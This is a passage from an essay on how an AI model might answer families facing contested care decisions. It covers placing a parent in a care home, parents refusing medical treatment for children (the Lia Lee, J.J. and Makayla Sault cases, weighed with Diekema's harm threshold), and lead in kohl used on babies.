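Community norms give the relatives' objection more weight, but they don't always rule out a care home. In another of the Taiwanese studies, some carers thought that a good nursing home and frequent visits fulfilled their filial duty, while others thought any placement violated it. If the family decides together, as Fan holds, the daughter has a say too, so her brothers and aunts can't decide without her that she will do the work. Someone who puts obedience first might still say that she must keep her father at home if that was his wish, even if her brothers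 do nothing.

On the individualist view, she may stop caring for him herself, as long as she doesn't abandon him. A pluralist assistant would explain these views and rule out only neglect and abuse.

The assistant could begin by saying that arranging good care can be a way of looking after him, and that many families who value this duty choose a care home, although others disagree. It should then ask what he would have wanted, what help she has now, and whether she believes in the duty her relatives describe. If she sounds desperate, or afraid that she might hurt him or herself, the assistant should direct her to urgent help before discussing anything else.

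It could also help her prepare for a family meeting by drafting a rota that shows what "he belongs at home" would require. Suppose he needs someone with him for 60 daytime hours a week. If a day centre covers 24 hours and her two brothers take 8 each, she is left with 20, and the family still has to divide the nights. Her brothers may accept this, or they may change their minds about a care home once they see the hours.

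If a woman's family refuse to help her care for an older relative and still object to a care home, the assistant should tell her that their disapproval doesn't oblige her to do all the work herself. She needs to arrange safe care before she stops, and to check who has the legal authority to move him.

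## People who cannot speak for themselves

Deferring to people's choices is easiest when they bear the consequences themselves. A baby can't choose whether to share a bed with a grandmother who takes sleeping pills, and a man with advanced dementia can't weigh the case for a care home. Other adults are able to decide but aren't free to, because a husband or parent controls whether they see a doctor. In all these cases, an assistant needs a harm threshold, a level of expected harm above which it stops deferring to the family. Most of the debate about where that threshold lies concerns parents who refuse treatment for a sick child.

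### Best interests and the harm threshold

When an adult has lost the ability to decide, doctors and relatives usually start from what he said he wanted while he was well. A small child has never formed such wishes, so courts and doctors look to the child's best interests. *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (Diekema, 2004) quotes Beauchamp and Childress's definition, which requires the decision-maker to find the option with the highest net benefit for the patient.

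Diekema, an American paediatrician, thinks this is the wrong test for overruling parents, because nobody holds parents to it in other decisions. When he takes his own children along on the drive to get his morning coffee, he puts them at a small risk for no benefit to them. Parents with several children sometimes have to put one child's interests second. The standard also doesn't settle whose idea of the child's good should count. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion for their child may sincerely believe that it would deny the child salvation, and therefore that refusing is best for the child.

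His alternative is to ask whether the parents' decision significantly increases the likelihood of serious harm compared with the other options. Before the state forces treatment on a child, he wants it to meet eight conditions:

1. The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is close enough that someone has to act now.
3. The child needs the refused treatment to avoid the harm.
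4. Good evidence shows that the treatment works.
5. The treatment does not itself carry a significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefits and burdens is much better than that of the parents' choice.
6. No option that is more acceptable to the parents, and intrudes less on their authority, would prevent the harm.
7. The state would act in the same way in all similar cases.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

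The harm threshold gives families more freedom than the best interests standard because a choice can be second best without being seriously harmful. Suppose one cream clears eczema in 90 of 100 children and a milder one, which the parents prefer, clears it in 80. If the creams are otherwise alike, the best interests standard, taken literally, requires the stronger one. The harm threshold allows the milder one because the worst likely result is a few more weeks of itching.

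*How should we decide how to treat the child* (Archard, Cave and Brierley, 2023) defends the best interests standard against a threshold of significant harm. Some activists and academics want the threshold because it would give parents more say against doctors and courts. The choice of standard seems to make little difference in life-or-death cases. *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions* compares more than 30 years of cases from England and Wales, where judges apply best interests, with cases from Germany and the Netherlands, where they apply a harm threshold. Courts authorised treatment intended to save a child's life in 30 of 32 cases.

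What counts as harm also depends on what people believe. If a transfusion deprived a child of salvation, the doctor who gave it would be doing serious harm. Diekema avoids this problem by ignoring the parents' reasons and considering only the likely outcome, which in practice means an outcome that doctors can observe. His eighth condition, which relies on what most parents would agree on, has a similar weakness, since most parents in a minority group may reject something that most parents in the country accept.

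### Harmful traditional practices

Every UN member state except the United States has ratified the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 24(3) requires governments to take effective and appropriate measures "with a view to abolishing traditional practices prejudicial to the health of children". The drafters were thinking mainly of female genital cutting but chose general wording. Like Article 12 of UNESCO's declaration, the clause means that custom does not justify violating a right.

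The article doesn't define how much harm is too much, and it applies more clearly to what families do to children than to the treatments they refuse for them. Article 30 protects an Indigenous child's right to enjoy his or her own culture, so a practice has to be harmful, not just unfamiliar to outsiders, to fall under the article. An assistant that warns about a Nigerian eye cosmetic should be as firm about amber teething necklaces, which many parents in Europe and North America buy and which can choke or strangle a baby.

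### Lia Lee

Anne Fadiman's *The Spirit Catches You and You Fall Down* (1997) became required reading at many American medical schools. It tells the story of Lia Lee, whose parents were Hmong refugees from Laos who had settled in Merced, California. Lia had her first seizure in 1982, when she was three months old, after her sister slammed the front door. Her parents believed the noise had woken a *dab*, an evil spirit, which stole her soul. They grieved for her, but they also knew that Hmong people with this illness often grow up to be healers. According to NYU's summary of the book, most of the health professionals who treated Lia didn't know her parents saw it this way.

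The hospital had no Hmong interpreters, and a junior doctor misdiagnosed Lia's first seizure. Doctors later recognised her epilepsy and prescribed a series of drugs, changing the prescriptions 23 times in less than four years by Fadiman's count. Her parents couldn't read the labels and thought the medicines were making her worse. They did not always give her the drugs, and they called in shamans, sacrificed roosters and tied strings around her wrist (*Lia Lee dies at 30; figure in cultural dispute over epilepsy treatment*, Los Angeles Times, 2012).

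Her doctors worked hard to treat her and feared that the seizures would destroy her brain. When she was about three, the authorities put her in foster care for a year because her parents weren't giving the drugs as prescribed. In 1986, some months after she came home, she had her worst seizure and lost all higher brain function. Doctors sent her home, expecting her to die. Her family looked after her for 26 years, until she died at 30.

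She might not have been fine even if her parents had followed instructions. According to the University of Pittsburgh's account, she entered the vegetative state after septic shock, an extreme reaction to infection. One of her doctors told Fadiman that a seizure drug may have lowered her resistance to infection. Her parents may have been partly right about the medicines, but they were wrong to think she could safely go without them, since long seizures can kill.

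By Diekema's conditions, the doctors had a strong case that Lia was at risk of serious harm, but a weaker one that nothing less than removing her from her parents would help, because nobody had first given them a simple set of drugs and explained it through a competent interpreter. The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Medical neglect* lists doctors' failings, including not appreciating what influences a family's choices, alongside parents' refusals. If the doctors had asked Kleinman's question about what the family most fears from the treatment, they might have learned of the parents' worry years earlier.

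An assistant that speaks Hmong could now explain a prescription to such parents at any hour, including which drug they must never stop suddenly and which side effects need a doctor, without endorsing or disputing their belief in the spirit. But it shouldn't treat Lia's story as a guide to Hmong families. *Cultural Competence Reexamined* cites the anthropologist Janelle Taylor's critique of Fadiman's book when it objects to treating culture as fixed. An assistant that expected every Hmong parent to distrust epilepsy drugs would repeat the mistake of the nurse who thought she knew how Hispanic patients express pain.

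### Two girls with leukaemia

In August 2014 doctors in Hamilton, Ontario, diagnosed acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in an 11-year-old girl from the Six Nations of the Grand River, a Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) community. The courts call her J.J. The Ontario Court of Justice's *Hamilton Health Sciences Corp. v. D.H.* (2014) records that her chance of a cure was 90 to 95% with chemotherapy, and that her doctors knew of no child who had survived without it. Twelve days after treatment began, her mother withdrew consent in order to use traditional medicine.

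The local child protection agency investigated, found a devoted mother and declined to intervene. The hospital then asked the court to act. Justice Gethin Edward agreed with the doctors that J.J. could not make the decision herself. J.J. had looked to her mother for every answer, though one of the doctors admitted never talking to her without her mother in the room.

He nevertheless dismissed the hospital's application in November. Canada's constitution protects Aboriginal rights, and under the Supreme Court's test, a practice qualifies if it is integral to a community's distinctive culture and continues a practice from before Europeans arrived. Edward found that Six Nations medicine met this test. He added that the right couldn't depend on whether the medicine was "proven to work by employing the western medical paradigm", because that would let courts erode Aboriginal rights. He held that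 J.J. was not a child in need of protection, since the mother was exercising a constitutional right.

The last step is the weak one, because a right to use traditional medicine doesn't obviously include a right to stop a child's chemotherapy, and Edward never weighs one against the other. Hasham, in *Aboriginal medicine ruling sparks instant controversy*, reports that legal experts doubted that Edward had adequately considered the girl's own rights. Edward also stressed that the mother's beliefs were deep and lifelong, whereas for Diekema, a parent's sincerity has no bearing on whether the child will die.

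In January 2015 the family said the cancer was in remission. She had received nearly two weeks of chemotherapy, which can put leukaemia into remission for a time without curing it. The cancer returned in March, according to CTV News' *Ailing aboriginal girl now receiving both chemo and traditional medicine*, and by April she was having both chemotherapy and traditional medicine.

That month, at the request of all the parties, Edward clarified his ruling. The Indigenous Law Centre's *Hamilton Health Sciences Corp v DH* summarises the new text as holding that "the best interests of the child remain paramount" and that the right to traditional medicine is one factor in judging those interests. Edward found support for this in Haudenosaunee culture, which regards children as gifts from the Creator, and in the mother's words at the time of the trial: "I will not let my baby die." A joint statement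 from the Government of Ontario (2015), Six Nations and the family said that the child's treatment would use the best of both traditional and Western medicine.

The compromise had been hard to reach the previous summer. The hospital's lawyer told the medical journal CMAJ that staff had allowed a ceremony on the ward and accepted traditional medicines as long as they didn't interfere with the chemotherapy. The family thought this condition ranked one medicine above the other. Doctors do have to check for interactions, but they could have asked the healer to help.

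Makayla Sault, also 11 and from the neighbouring Mississaugas of the New Credit First Nation, herself asked to stop chemotherapy. Doctors had given her a 72% chance of survival with it, according to her parents' statement, printed in full in the Two Row Times' *Family of Makayla Sault speak out about their experiences*. In 11 weeks she had four severe infections, went into septic shock and at times couldn't sit up. She told her parents that she didn't want to die "weak and sick in a hospital", and they agreed to stop. Child protection workers investigated and closed the file.

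She died in January 2015 after a stroke. Her family blames heart damage from the chemotherapy, but their account can't establish the cause, and untreated leukaemia is also fatal. A coroner opened an investigation, as Mohney (2015) reported in *Coroner Investigates Death of Girl Who Refused Chemotherapy*.

Diekema discusses a third child, Colin Newmark, whose Christian Scientist parents refused chemotherapy for his lymphoma.

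| Child | Chance of survival with chemotherapy | Who wanted to refuse or stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin Newmark, Delaware | Under 40% | His parents | The court respected the refusal |
| Makayla Sault, Ontario | 72% | Makayla, with her parents' support | The agency closed its file |
| J.J., Ontario | 90–95% | Her mother | The court declined to intervene |

The authorities let the parents' choice stand for all three children, although the harm threshold supports intervention far more strongly for J.J. than for Colin. Makayla's case falls between theirs because her odds were good, but the treatment was making her suffer badly, and she could explain what she wanted and why. A strict reading of Diekema's fifth condition would rule out forcing almost any chemotherapy on a child, because the drugs are dangerous. He reads it as a matter of balance, so somebody still has to decide how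 much suffering a given chance of survival is worth.

Forced treatment also did particular harm in Ontario because Canada had, for more than a century, taken Indigenous children from their families and sent them to residential schools. Makayla's parents say a doctor threatened, in front of her, to have her and her brothers taken away, and that afterwards she shook whenever she approached the hospital. The threat made it harder for her to go back for care she still needed.

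### Kohl on a baby's eyes

Suppose a mother asks how to line her baby's eyes with kohl, because his grandmother wants to strengthen them and keep off the evil eye. Families from West Africa to South Asia use kohl on babies, under names such as tiro, surma and kajal. Many traditional kinds consist largely of ground galena, a lead ore.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2012) described a six-month-old boy in Boston, of Nigerian descent, whose parents had put tiro on his eyelids. The powder was 82.6% lead. His blood contained 13 micrograms of lead per decilitre, and the agency now treats 3.5 as high for a child. Lead damages the developing brain, and researchers have found no safe level. Babies can swallow the powder when they rub their eyes and then suck their fingers. The damage is invisible at first, so a grandmother who used a powder like this on all her own children may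 have seen nothing wrong.

The best interests standard clearly rules out kohl, because it does nothing for a baby's eyesight and may poison him. The harm threshold is harder to apply. Daily use for months could do serious harm, but a court order would fail Diekema's sixth condition because explaining the risk and offering a substitute would probably be enough.

However, Diekema's conditions are about force, and an assistant that answers questions doesn't force anyone. It can warn about risks far below his threshold, because a warning takes no authority from the parents. The threshold is more useful for deciding what the assistant should refuse to help with. In this case, the assistant should decline to explain how to put kohl on the baby unless a laboratory has shown that the product contains no lead. Some kohl is made of soot, but parents can't confirm that from the colour or the seller's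 word.

The assistant should then ask whether anyone has already used kohl on him. If so, he needs a blood test for lead. The assistant could also suggest another way to give him the protection the grandmother wants, such as a blessing without the powder or a charm on the wall, out of his reach.

### What an assistant can do

Justice Edward heard seven days of evidence, including testimony from doctors and an Indigenous health scholar, and a lawyer represented J.J. An assistant may have only three sentences from one relative. It can't examine the baby, check that a doctor really approved a dose, talk to the child alone or call back the next day. A doctor in Ontario who suspects neglect has to report it. If a company let its assistant make such reports, the assistant would be sending social workers to homes based on unverified accounts, and Lia Lee's history suggests how much harm a mistaken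 removal can do.

An assistant can still inform, decline to help with the harmful part, urge the family to get care, and offer a safer form of the practice. If J.J.'s mother had written to an assistant, it should have told her plainly what her daughter's chances were with and without chemotherapy. It should have declined to design a herbal treatment to replace the drugs. But it could have asked what frightened her most about the chemotherapy, and helped her write to the hospital to request better control of the side effects and a meeting between the oncologist and the healer.

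An assistant can fail the child by leaving out the risk or by refusing to help. If it explains how to apply the kohl without mentioning lead, the mother has no reason to stop. If it says only that it can't help, she may guess that something is wrong, or she may ask the grandmother instead. She may also leave kohl out of her next question, as the man in Lagos might leave out his tea after a lecture. Then, if the baby becomes ill, the assistant won't have the information it needs to suggest a lead test.

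A refusal with an explanation and an alternative avoids most of this, but it doesn't suit requests whose purpose is harmful, such as how to hide a child's injuries from a teacher. The assistant should refuse those outright and say where the child or the parent can get help.

The same means apply to adults who can't make their own decisions. If the daughter in Case C asked how to hide sleeping tablets in her father's food, the assistant should not suggest a dose. Sedatives make falls more likely, and he can't tell anyone if he feels unwell. The assistant could tell her that a doctor may be able to treat whatever is keeping him awake, and help her find someone to take over for a few nights.

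An adult under pressure can speak for herself if she has the chance. If a pregnant woman in Huancayo tells an assistant that her husband keeps her from seeing a doctor, the assistant should first ask whether anyone else reads her phone, then tell her the danger signs in pregnancy and help her plan a way to reach a clinic. It should let her choose when to act, because she knows best what her husband might do. If her husband instead asks how to keep her at home, the assistant should decline but still tell him the danger signs, because he may be the one who decides whether to call for help.

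### Where each position draws the line

Universalists apply the same standard to every child. They hold that a baby in Kano has the same claim to a lead-free childhood as a baby in Boston, and Article 24(3) supports this view.

Defenders of community norms can use the community's own values to judge which practices are unacceptable, as Edward did when he cited Haudenosaunee respect for children. They will be slower to treat an unfamiliar practice as harm, and they can point out that removing a child from her people also harms her. But members of a community that values its children have their own reason to keep lead out of the children's eyes once they know about it.

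Individualists defer less readily to a parent or carer than to a patient. A child's wishes gain weight as she becomes able to understand the choice. Makayla's request to stop therefore carries more weight than the decision of J.J.'s mother, even though both girls were 11.

Pluralists treat serious, preventable harm to a person who can't consent as one of the shared limits, and leave families free to decide when there is no such harm. They would let a grandmother choose the prayers, the food and the baby's name, but they wouldn't let her put kohl on the baby's eyes, because it can contain lead.

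All four can therefore accept the same answer about kohl and the same warning to J.J.'s mother. They disagree about who should decide if she still refuses after hearing the warning. A universalist would send the case to a court. Someone who puts the community first might want Six Nations' own institutions to decide, particularly after what Canadian institutions did to earlier generations of Six Nations children. An assistant has no authority to settle that dispute, but it can tell the mother that delay is dangerous and that she may not have to choose between the two medicines.
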